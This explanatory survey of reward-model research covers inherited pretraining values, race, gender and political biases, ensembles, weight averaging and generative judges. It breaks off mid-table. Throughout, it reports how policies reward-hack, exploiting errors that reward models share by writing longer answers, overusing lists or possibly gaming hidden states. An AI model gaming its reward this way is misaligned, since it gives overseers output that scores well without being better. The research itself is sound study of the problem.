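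Training on the same preference data can also make reward models from different families score answers similarly. *PoEM* (2026) approximates the scores of Skywork's 8B Llama reward model with a weighted sum of other reward models' scores. Five smaller Skywork models, built on Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 and trained on the same preference data, explained 87% of the variation in its scores between answers to the same prompt, while nine reward models from other groups explained 55%. The Skywork models were also more accurate on RewardBench 2, which may account for part of the difference. Even so, a developer who chooses a reward model only by its family could overlook an equally important similarity in preference data.

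### Letting the reward model read the policy's hidden states

Repeated retraining keeps a reward model up to date but takes a lot of computation and usually new labels. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, propose a cheaper method called R2M. In addition to the text of an answer, the reward model receives the hidden states from the policy's last layer. Each training step works as follows:

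1. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and the program saves its hidden states.
2. The reward model reads each answer and computes its own hidden state at the last token. A small added module, called cross-attention, uses this to pick out relevant information from the policy's hidden states.
3. The scoring head receives a weighted average of the reward model's own hidden state and the new information. The first has all the weight at the start of training, and its share gradually falls to 60% or 70%.
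4. The policy trains on the resulting scores with RLOO or GRPO.
5. The reward model treats its highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt as a new preference pair. It trains only the added module and the scoring head on these pairs, using the Bradley–Terry loss and a term that spreads the scores further apart.

The added module can connect models whose hidden states differ in size, so the method does not require a shared family. The researchers used Skywork's 8B Llama 3.1 reward model to train a Llama 3 policy and a Qwen2.5 policy to answer general questions. They also trained a Pythia policy to summarise Reddit posts, using a Pythia reward model. These are the win rates with RLOO, with a correction for answer length in the first two rows:

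| Policy | Before training | Frozen reward model | Only the scoring head updated | R2M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.5% | 21.9% | 23.2% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.9% | 28.4% | 31.0% | 34.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B (summaries) | 42.3% | 75.3% | 66.9% | 81.6% |

R2M did best in all three cases, and GRPO gave similar gains. Updating the scoring head alone brought nearly half of the improvement for the first two policies but made the summaries worse, so the hidden states seem to help. Replacing them with random noise lowered the Llama policy's win rate to 25.4%, below its win rate with the frozen reward model.

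The reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback also rose, from 72.3% to 77.4% with the Qwen policy and to 78.6% with the Llama policy. This is surprising because R2M creates its new preference pairs from the reward model's own scores and adds no outside judgements. The researchers attribute the gain to information the policy's hidden states already carry about which answers people prefer. In their tests, the hidden states of two preferred answers, or of two rejected ones, were more alike than those of a preferred and a rejected answer.

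R2M added about twice as many points for the Llama policy as for the Qwen policy. Sharing a family with the reward model might have helped, but the Llama policy was also more than twice as large, and the two had different training settings. The method could let the policy exploit the reward model in a new way, by learning hidden states that raise its score without improving the text. The researchers saw no sign of this, but their question-answering runs were short, with 51,200 answers in all.

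## What values does a reward model inherit from its pretraining?

Reward models built on Llama tend to score words about individual achievement higher, and words about relationships lower, than those built on Gemma. Christian and colleagues (2026) traced this difference to the pretrained models. Training on about 100,000 preference pairs removed most of the gap between Llama and Gemma, but the same amount did not close the gap with Qwen. The team did not train a policy, so it is unclear how much of the difference would show in a chatbot's answers. Several other biases in reward models seem to come from the preference data instead.

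### Scoring every possible one-word answer

If an answer is limited to one token, researchers can score every possible answer, so they can't miss a high-scoring one as they could with a sample. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced this method, now called exhaustive token search, in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They took the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", supplied each token in the vocabulary as the answer, and sorted the tokens by score. This takes about 128,000 scores for a Llama 3 reward model and about 256,000 for a Gemma one. Many of the tokens are word fragments, pieces of code or emoji.

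The researchers applied it to ten public reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The clearest contrast was between two GRM reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. They appear to be the two GRM models that Razin and colleagues used to train policies. The 2B Gemma version gave its highest scores to "LOVE" and other spellings of "love", along with "felicity". The 3B Llama version scored "freedom" highest, at 3.36, although "LOVE" scored nearly as high, at 3.25.

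The two reward models differed even more at the bottom of the ranking. The Gemma version gave its lowest scores to slurs and words about violence, while the Llama version gave most of its lowest scores to code fragments. In 2025 the researchers suggested that one reward model showed more influence from harmlessness training and the other from helpfulness training. But if both learned from the same preferences, the pretrained models are a more likely cause.

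Across all ten reward models, sharing a pretrained model explained 27% of the variation in how similar their rankings were. But in a regression that also included closeness on the RewardBench leaderboard, closeness had a coefficient of 0.69 and sharing a pretrained model only 0.05. This analysis can't cleanly separate the two factors, because the top three reward models on the leaderboard were all 27B Gemma models.

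### Agency and communion

The words "love" and "freedom" are a small sample, and a result from one prompt could be a fluke. For the 2026 study, Christian and colleagues therefore wrote 54 variations of the prompt, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They also used a dictionary that psychologists had built and validated to measure two broad kinds of value in text, agency and communion. Agency covers individual goals and includes words such as "success", "skills" and "freedom". Communion covers relationships and includes words such as "love", "friends" and "family".

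The team scored these words with the same ten reward models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma. When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama group ranked agency words higher than the Gemma group did, and the Gemma group ranked communion words higher. When the prompt asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. The reversal is consistent with a difference in values, because a reward model that gave certain words high scores regardless of the question would rank them highly under both kinds of prompt.

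The effect was medium-sized, with a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, a d of 0.4 means that they overlap heavily, and a random draw from the higher group is higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models both had more communion (relationship) words than agency (achievement) words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the gap was larger for Gemma. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

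A second dictionary, which covers five moral themes, gave less consistent results. When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based ones did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same group of models ranked the words higher under both prompts, which suggests a general leaning towards certain words more than a moral preference.

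Ten reward models are also a small sample. Eight of them came from three developers, and public reward models often share preference data. Differences in training could therefore be mistaken for differences between model families, which is why the later experiments matter.

### Tracing the gap to the pretrained models

To find the source of the gap, Christian and colleagues ranked 82 agency and communion nouns by their probability under the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Llama ranked agency nouns higher and Gemma ranked communion nouns higher, and again the pattern reversed for the worst thing. The pretrained-only versions showed the same pattern, so fine-tuning by Meta and Google can't be its only source.

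The researchers then compared Gemma and Llama over their whole shared vocabulary. They used the formula that motivated POLAR, which treats the log-ratio of two models' probabilities as a reward. In this case, training Gemma on the reward would turn it into Llama. A token has a high implicit reward if Llama gives it a much higher probability than Gemma does, so sorting tokens by this reward should, in theory, reveal the biggest differences between the models.

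In practice, the raw ratio mostly finds junk. Both models give nearly all tokens a tiny probability, and one tiny number can easily be thousands of times larger than another. The team therefore multiplied the log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

weighted score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p is the probability under Gemma and q the probability under Llama. Some invented numbers show the effect:

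| Token | Probability under Gemma | Probability under Llama | Log-ratio | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 5% | 40% | 2.08 | 0.47 |
| Love | 60% | 20% | −1.10 | −0.44 |
| Stray code fragment | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100 million | 9.21 | 0.00000005 |

The code fragment is the most important difference by raw log-ratio, although neither model would ever write it. Weighting moves it to the middle of the list.

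To check the weighted score, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma 2 2B to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "duty", "honor" and "obedience". When they compared the copy with the original, the weighted score ranked all ten words at the top, while the raw log-ratio missed some of them.

In the real comparison, "Freedom" had the highest score among the 85,517 shared tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest, above only a formatting mark. Llama and Gemma therefore differ more on these two words than on almost any others, at least for this prompt. The tokens just below "Freedom" were "That" and "Un", so the list also contains some noise.

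The same contrast appeared in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion), and it generally grew with model size. Larger models may differ more in their values, but the weighted score also rises when a model puts more of its probability on a single answer, so the trend could partly reflect greater certainty.

It is still unknown how the leaning gets from these probabilities into the reward scores, since an ordinary reward model replaces the vocabulary layer with a randomly initialised scalar head. People may tend to prefer answers that a language model also rates as likely. The head could then learn to rely on whatever in the hidden state marks an answer as likely, and so pick up each family's leanings. Consistent with this, the 2025 study found that more common English words tended to get higher scores, even after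 the researchers controlled for how positive the words were. The effect was significant in five of the ten reward models for the "greatest thing" prompt and in eight for the "worst thing" prompt.

### How much preference data removes the gap?

Public reward models differ in many ways, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same preference data and settings for both. They trained one pair of reward models on Skywork's collection of about 77,000 preferences, and others on 13,000 to 106,000 preferences from the Unified Feedback collection.

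In the Skywork runs, the gap was widest at the first checkpoint, after 1,000 steps. It narrowed until about step 4,000 as the two reward models moved towards each other, then stayed roughly constant until training ended at step 9,578. The Gemma version raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "teachers", while the Llama version raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered its score for "accuracy".

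The source of the data made little difference, but the gap shrank as the dataset grew, and removing most of it took about 100,000 pairs. Nvidia's 82,000 pairs are below that figure, and the roughly 350,000 that Malik and colleagues used are well above it. Both teams trained larger reward models, though, for which the threshold may differ.

Qwen did not follow this pattern. A reward model based on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma one, and this preference didn't weaken during training on the Skywork data. After training on 106,000 pairs from the other collection, the gap with Llama remained. The researchers call this part of the work exploratory.

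A clear gap also remained between Llama and Gemma versions of GRM, even after training on more than 630,000 pairs. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) introduced the GRM method, which keeps the vocabulary layer alongside the scoring head and adds a loss term that preserves the network's ability to generate text. This might also preserve pretraining biases, but nobody trained an ordinary reward model on the same data to check. The "Love" and "Freedom" reward models were both GRMs, so the best-known example of inherited values may be an unusually strong one.

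The bias might also be less durable than the controlled runs suggest. In these runs, Christian and colleagues used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small set of additions to them. They also used LoRA to make Gemma favour authority, but at 20 times the learning rate. Training all the weights, or using a higher learning rate, might remove more of the gap with the same data.

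### From one-word scores to a policy's answers

One-word answers make a complete search possible, but they are a narrow test of values. Users rarely ask for the greatest thing ever, and a reward model for chat assistants learns mostly from answers of many sentences. Its scores for single tokens can be odd. After training, the Qwen-based reward model gave its highest score to "ERCHANTABILITY", a fragment of "merchantability", which is a common word in software licences. In 2025 the researchers used an automated search to find high-scoring answers of several tokens, which showed similar patterns, but they did not test the difference between model families on ordinary conversations.

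Christian and colleagues expect the bias to reach policies because reinforcement learning favours high-scoring answers. The closed-form optimum shows how this could happen. Suppose the reference model is three times as likely to answer "love" as "freedom", and the reward model scores "love" 0.5 higher. With a λ of 0.5, the optimal policy is about eight times as likely to answer "love" as "freedom". If the reward model instead scored "freedom" 0.5 higher, the two answers would be almost equally likely. A policy and a reward model from the same family could therefore reinforce each other's biases, and the KL penalty would preserve the bias already in the reference model.

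That calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum and that the leaning affects full answers as much as single words. The evidence from policies is indirect. Murthy and colleagues found that differences between Qwen and Llama policies persisted through preference training. But their PPO runs used the same reward model for both policies, so they didn't test whether reward models inherit values from pretraining.

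*Value Drifts* (2025) suggests that the reward model's influence on values may be small. It tracks a policy's stances on contested topics through each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning changed these stances early and sometimes a lot, while preference training changed them very little. Models fine-tuned on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, became consistently more neutral, probably because GPT-3.5 often declined to take sides. If this holds generally, a developer worried about a policy's values should examine the fine-tuning examples before the reward model.

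### Which other biases come from pretraining?

The strongest evidence against inheritance comes from *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025), a study of race and gender. Kumar, He and colleagues added short statements such as "I am a woman." to the start of otherwise identical answers, then tested which version a model favoured, both before and after preference training.

Before training, the pretrained models favoured different statements. Flan-T5, for example, strongly favoured "I am white" over "I am hispanic", and Falcon did the reverse. After training on votes from Reddit advice forums, the reward models favoured much the same statements, whatever model they had started from. They generally preferred "I am a woman" to "I am a man", and "I am black" to the other racial statements. A Llama 2 reward model trained on legal advice preferred an answer with "I am a woman"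 to the same answer without it 98.8% of the time.

The preference data also determined the direction of the bias. Reward models trained on Anthropic's comparisons of model-written answers generally gave higher scores to answers without such a statement. Kumar and colleagues reduced the bias by adding copies of the training pairs with randomly chosen statements attached, with almost no loss of accuracy.

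These biases converged with only around 10,000 pairs in each Reddit dataset, whereas Christian and colleagues needed about 100,000, so the amount of data can't explain the difference. A plausible explanation is that preference data overrides pretraining quickly on traits it is relevant to, and slowly on traits it has little to do with. Answers on advice forums often begin with something about the writer, and votes may have favoured those answers, but few preference pairs require a choice between love and freedom.

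Preference data also explains some simpler tendencies in reward models. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, an analysis of a reward model built on GPT-J, found that web addresses sharply lowered the model's scores for answers. A reader then checked the Anthropic comparisons on which the model had been trained and found 940 pairs in which only the rejected answer contained a web address, and 199 in which only the preferred answer did.

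Preference data probably explains only part of reward models' stylistic biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested Gemma and Llama reward models trained on the Skywork data. When only one of two answers in that data used a list or similar structure, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, but the trained reward models chose the structured version of an answer 89.5% of the time. The imbalance for jargon was only 54.4%, yet the reward models favoured jargon far more often than people did. Training may have exaggerated small imbalances in the data, or the pretrained models may have contributed. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports that five strong reward models still had biases towards length, sycophancy and overconfidence, and favoured the styles of particular language models.

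The low scores for some groups of people probably come from preference data too. In the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues compared the ten reward models with votes from 12,515 users of a website where people rank about 7,500 things, people and ideas. These users are not a representative sample. "Black people" came about 200th in the human ranking but averaged about 6,600th across the reward models. The researchers suspect that terms for these groups appear mostly in rejected answers in data meant to teach harmlessness, but they did not check the data.

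Political bias is harder to trace. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found that three public reward models scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones on the same topics. They then trained Pythia reward models of three sizes to tell true statements from false ones, using four datasets with political content removed. Left-leaning statements still scored higher in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, and the gap was usually wider in larger models. The bias favoured the left on climate and labour unions but the right on taxes.

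Those datasets contained almost no politics, so pretraining is a plausible source of the left lean. Differences in style between true and false statements might explain the lean for one dataset but not for the other three. However, earlier work that Fulay and colleagues cite found that pretrained models leaned further right and moved left during fine-tuning, so the reward models can't simply have copied a left-leaning starting point. Fulay and colleagues trained models from only one family, and they do not settle where the lean comes from.

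Many reward models share some leanings. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models' scores for answers to opinion surveys with the answers of 60 demographic groups in the United States. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but they tended to match the same groups best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The closest matches were people from the South and people with less formal education. This pattern could come from similar preference data or from pretraining on much the same web text, and the study doesn't separate the two.

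*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 reward models. The leading models scored sentences that contradict stereotypes about race and religion higher than sentences that repeat them, but did the reverse for gender and occupation. Models with higher RewardBench scores tended to avoid racial stereotypes more (correlation 0.56) but gender stereotypes less (−0.37). The study doesn't identify the source of these biases.

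A bias in a reward model's scores doesn't always affect the policy trained on them. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that Skywork's 8B Qwen3 reward model scored identical answers higher when the prompt described a white or male person. That bias alone would not change a policy trained with GRPO, which only compares answers to the same prompt. But the reward model also scored answers higher when they were tailored to the person in the prompt, so GRPO would teach the policy to treat people differently.

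## Do reward models with different pretraining correct each other's errors?

Reward models with different pretraining correct some of each other's errors. The average of five reward models picks better answers than a single model, and the gain is larger when the five come from separate pretraining runs. But these models also share some errors, which averaging can't remove and a policy can exploit. In a 2026 test, four reward models from three families reduced error only about as much as 1.5 independent models would have.

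### Averaging and marking down disagreement

An ensemble is a group of reward models that all score the same answer. Suppose three reward models give a good answer 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and a rambling one 0.2, 0.3 and 2.5. A policy trained against the third model alone would learn to ramble. Averaging the scores still puts the rambling answer slightly ahead, at 1.0 against 0.9. Two more cautious rules put the good answer ahead. Taking the lowest score gives the good answer 0.8 and the rambling one 0.2, and subtracting the standard deviation from the mean gives them 0.8 and −0.1. If all three reward models overrated rambling, none of these rules would help.

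Bradley–Terry training doesn't fix the zero point of a reward model's scores for a prompt. This does no harm when an ensemble uses the mean of its models' scores, but when it uses the lowest score, that score may be lowest only because its model has the lowest zero point. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this with a small extra loss term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each preference pair towards zero.

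How much averaging helps depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. If J reward models have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, then

variance of the average error = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

An ensemble of J reward models whose errors have pairwise correlation ρ is therefore equivalent to J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) models with independent errors. At a correlation of 0.5, five models are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and a thousand to just under two.

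Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, connect this formula to best-of-n. If the errors have light tails, the ensemble overstates the quality of the answer it picks by at most √(2v log n) on average, where v is roughly the variance of the average error. Going from the best of 16 answers to the best of 256 doubles log n, so v would have to halve to keep the limit the same. With a correlation of 0.5, adding reward models can't quite halve v.

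### Five pretraining runs and 25 reward models

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained T5, a Google text model, five times from scratch at each of three sizes. The five runs differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering helpfully, and summarising news accurately. This gave 25 reward models per size for each task. The reward models for the first two tasks learned from human comparisons, and those for the third learned to judge whether one text follows from another.

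The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out summary comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models differed much more when choosing the best of 64 summaries. Two models from the same pretraining run picked the same summary 43% of the time, compared with 26% for two from different runs.

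The reward models also scored the chosen summaries differently. When a 3B reward model chose from 64 summaries, it scored its choice on average 2.21 points higher than a random summary. The average gain was 1.96 points when scored by other reward models from the same pretraining run, and 1.68 points when scored by reward models from different runs. Checking one reward model against another from the same run therefore misses part of the reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that this affected Anthropic's 2022 study, which checked its reward model against a second one with the same pretraining data.

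The researchers then combined reward models in groups of five and averaged the scores within each group. The table gives the win rates of the chosen answers against answers from the SFT policy, with a larger T5 reward model as judge.

| Task and reward model size | Single reward model | Five from one pretraining run | Five from different pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (best of 64), 220M | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
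| Summaries, 770M | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3B | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpfulness (best of 32), 220M | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Helpfulness, 770M | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Helpfulness, 3B | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Separate pretraining helped in every row, even though the runs shared an architecture and a source of text. But a larger reward model can help as much as an ensemble. Five 770M reward models, with 3.85 billion parameters in total, only matched a single 3B model on summaries and did slightly better than it on helpfulness. Five 220M reward models did much worse than a single 770M model on summaries, despite having more parameters in total.

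The judge was trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models, so it might have shared their errors. The team therefore repeated the evaluation of the 3B reward models using PaLM 2, a Google language model that was not trained on those comparisons. Ensembles again beat single reward models on both tasks. Pretraining the ensemble members separately gave a significant further gain on summaries but not on helpfulness.

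Ensembles also allowed more reinforcement learning before quality fell. These are the larger reward model's average scores for summaries from policies trained against 770M reward models:

| KL penalty λ | Single reward model | Five from one pretraining run | Five from different pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |

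Weakening the penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 made the policy worse with a single reward model or with five from the same pretraining run, but better with five from different pretraining runs. With 220M reward models, the policy got worse even when they were pretrained separately.

### Errors that every member shares

The same study found faults that no ensemble prevented. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After training against an ensemble of separately pretrained reward models, the policy used lists in about 50% of its answers. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest stretch of wording they shared with the post. Policies trained for accuracy in news summaries learned to write short ones with fewer numbers, since a summary with fewer details is less likely to contain an error.

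In each case, policies trained against the individual members had mostly drifted in the same direction. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that an ensemble measures uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers in its training data but underestimates it far from that data. Training moves the policy's answers into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

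Suppose people slightly prefer longer summaries, and five reward models learn to add between 0.8 and 1.2 points for each extra sentence. The comparison data contains summaries of up to three sentences, but the policy now writes ten. Each sentence it adds still raises the lowest of the five scores by at least 0.8, so a rule that takes the lowest score would still teach the policy to write more.

Afrin and Shihab prove that when every reward model makes the same error, it can't be detected from the scores alone. For example, if every model overrates long answers by the same amount, their scores are identical to those of accurate models in a world where long answers really are that much better. Detecting the error requires outside evidence, such as new human judgements or a program that checks answers.

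Adding more reward models to the ensemble doesn't solve the problem either. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) analyse the policy that is optimal under the average of n reward models and a KL penalty. They assume that the reward models are independent draws from some training process and that scores are bounded. If the process has no systematic bias, the policy's true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the gold reward, with an upper bound on the gap that shrinks as 1/√n. Going from 5 reward models to 20 would halve this bound.

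If the process is biased, the policy approaches the optimum for the biased average instead. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that ensemble members often start from the same model, so their errors may be correlated. Their theorem also guarantees little when the KL penalty's weight, λ, is small, because the gap is at most proportional to a constant that can be as large as exp(2R/λ)/λ, where R is the largest possible score. With R = 1, that is about 109 for λ = 0.5 and about 5 billion for λ = 0.1. They did not test ensembles experimentally.

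### Why synthetic labels gave a more hopeful result

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, had reached a more hopeful conclusion a few months earlier. They used ensembles of five Pythia reward models built from the same pretrained model, differing only in the random initial weights of the scoring head and the order of the training data. A 7B reward model labelled the training pairs and served as the gold standard. In some experiments, the team reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

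In best-of-n sampling with 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single reward model. Two cautious ways of combining the ensemble's scores, taking the lowest or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean, showed no overoptimisation up to n = 12,500. Taking the plain mean led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy.

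With PPO, the cautious rules needed only a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which limited the policy's improvement. Ensembles of four or five reward models worked better than ensembles of three, with little difference between four and five.

The source of the labels probably explains much of the contrast with Eisenstein and colleagues. Coste and colleagues treat the gold model's judgements as true quality, so their labels contain no systematic error by that standard. Reversing labels at random adds noise, but no false pattern for every ensemble member to learn. Human comparisons can contain such patterns, including a preference for long answers. The theorem of Monteiro Paes and colleagues implies that averaging works much better when the labels have no such patterns.

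The two teams also stopped training their policies at different points. Coste and colleagues ran PPO for 3,000 steps in most runs, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained roughly to convergence at each KL penalty, which gives a policy more opportunity to find errors that the reward models share.

The size of the reward models may explain why the teams favoured different rules. Small reward models have more random error, so penalising disagreement is more useful with them. On summaries, Eisenstein and colleagues found that the cautious rules did slightly better than the mean in some tests with their smallest reward models, but worse with their largest.

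### Mixing whole model families

Llama, Gemma and Qwen differ from one another far more than five runs of T5 do, so one might expect mixing them to give more independent errors. Few experiments have tested this directly.

Afrin and Shihab tested a panel of four reward models (two DeBERTa, one Gemma 2B and one Mistral 7B) by using it to choose the best of 32 answers. They measured answer quality with a Llama-based reward model outside the panel. The panel reduced error about as much as 1.5 independent reward models would. Compared with a single DeBERTa model, it overstated the quality of the chosen answers by 33% less for one small policy and 46% less for another. The chosen answers' shortfall from the best available answer fell by less, 10% and 16%.

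The figure of 1.5 may be too low, because any error in the Llama standard looks like an error that the whole panel shares. Pairs of DeBERTa models were equivalent to only about 1.1 independent models, but the experiment included no pair from different families, so it can't show whether the larger panel did better because it mixed families or because it had more members.

A second test used school mathematics problems with known answers, which avoided the imperfect standard. The average of five reward models from the same three families picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single model did. The ensemble still picked a correct answer for only 10% of the problems, although about 37% had one among the 32 candidates. None of the five other ways of combining or choosing reward models reliably beat the plain mean.

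Studies of language models that judge answers without preference training also suggest that different models share errors. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2026 study by Kohli, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, in which nine leading models from seven families provided only about two independent votes.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a Qwen3 4B policy with a mixed panel of evaluators. The reward was the average log-probability of a "Yes" verdict from the policy itself and from frozen Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models. The reward curve was smoother than with one evaluator. But with long training, accuracy on mathematics problems rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. The panel wasn't fully independent, because the policy was one of its own evaluators.

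Training reward models on the same preference data may limit the benefit of mixing model families. *PoEM* and Christian and colleagues found that reward models from different families can score answers similarly after training on the same preferences, and that enough of this training removes most of the difference in values between Llama and Gemma. The training that makes reward models accurate may therefore make them less useful as checks on each other. A developer who wants independent errors should probably vary the preference data as well as the pretrained model.

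### Cheaper substitutes

A five-member ensemble has to score every answer five times and hold five networks in memory. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) argues that this is impractical for most organisations, which typically train only one reward model per domain.

Ensemble members can share most of their network to save computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three scoring heads on one 1.3B network and found less overoptimisation than in standard PPO. Each member can instead have its own small set of LoRA weights on top of a shared network. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), earlier work found that LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of separate heads.

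In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) average the weights of several reward models instead of their scores, so only one network has to be run. They fine-tune the reward models from one pretrained model, varying the data order, the training settings and the SFT checkpoint each one starts from. Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model usually stay close enough for averaging their weights to work, whereas averaging the weights of separately pretrained networks would normally produce nonsense.

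In the researchers' simplified model, averaging the reward models' network weights suppresses accidental quirks more strongly than averaging their scores. If a fraction p of training runs learn a feature, averaging the scores scales that feature's contribution by p, while averaging the weights scales it by p². A useful feature learned in 90% of runs and a quirk learned in 20% would be scaled by 0.9 and 0.2 under score averaging, but by 0.81 and 0.04 under weight averaging.

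Ramé and colleagues tested WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, on summaries of Reddit posts. A policy trained against an average of six reward models beat one trained against the best single reward model 79.4% of the time, as judged by the language model that had labelled the training data. Averaging ten reward models delayed reward hacking further but didn't raise the policy's peak quality. WARM also beat an ordinary ensemble, but one with only two members, to limit computation.

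Combining reward models from different pretraining runs helped most in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, but weight averaging can't combine such models. It also can't remove a bias that every run learns, because it only weakens features that some runs don't learn. For example, Ramé and colleagues note that if each reward model relies mainly on the length of a summary, the averaged model probably will too.

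## What changes when the reward model writes its verdict instead of giving a score?

A reward model that writes its verdict can follow written criteria and reason before deciding. Reasoning takes far more computation, and studies disagree about whether it leads to better policies. In the largest comparison so far, published in October 2026, reasoning made reward models more accurate, but those that answered directly trained the better policy in seven of eight settings. Using one model as both policy and reward model adds another risk, because the policy can learn to make exactly the mistakes that the reward model overlooks.

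### Keeping the vocabulary layer

A generative reward model, often called a judge, keeps the vocabulary layer that a scalar head would replace, and answers in words. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, the judge reads an instruction and two replies labelled A and B, and must name the reply that better fulfils the instruction. An answer-only judge writes the letter immediately, while a reasoning judge writes an analysis first, so its choice depends on that analysis as well as on the replies.

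Judges can also rate one answer at a time. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had the judge score each answer with a whole number from 0 to 9. Many answers would tie on such a coarse scale, and a policy learns little from answers with equal scores, so the reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each. If a judge gives 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, the reward is 7.4.

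A judge can be used before any preference training because it can still read and write, whereas a new scalar head starts from random weights. In the October study, an untuned 4B Qwen3 judge agreed with the gold labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Judges can also use written criteria. When Liu and colleagues gave an untuned 14B judge a list of criteria for each prompt, its agreement with a stronger model rose from 42 to 61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. After fine-tuning, the same criteria raised agreement only from 88 to 90, so preference training seems to teach most of what the lists contain.

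A scalar head may lose less than this suggests, since it is attached to the same pretrained network. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also tests judges whose score is the probability that they answer "Yes" when asked whether a response is good. Its main conclusions about scalar reward models held for these judges too.

The main drawback is the computation needed to generate the reasoning. At the highest setting that Liu and colleagues used, a judge wrote about 980 tokens for each answer it scored. They needed 32 GPUs to run the judge, as many as they used to train the policy, and a run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours. Eight answers to one prompt make 28 pairs, and training with a judge that compared answers in pairs took about six times as long. A pairwise judge may also favour whichever reply comes first, so developers often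 run each comparison twice, with the order swapped.

### More accurate judges, worse policies

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov carried out the October study, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, entirely with Qwen3 models and creative writing. They first trained a 32B answer-only judge on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, counting the story with more votes as the better one. This judge agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs and became the gold standard. It labelled further pairs of stories, and the team used those labels to train judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters then learned from these judges by online DPO:

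1. The policy writes two new stories for each prompt.
2. The judge compares them in both orders, and the program drops the pair if the two verdicts cancel out.
3. DPO makes the preferred story more likely and the other less likely.
4. Every ten steps, the program saves a sample of the policy's stories, which the gold judge later compares with others to give the policy an Elo rating.

In Elo ratings, which come from chess, a lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected win rate of 64%.

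On fixed pairs of human stories, reasoning judges were more accurate than answer-only judges at every size. In policy training, the order usually reversed:

| Policy | Judge | Answer-only judge's lead in peak gold Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
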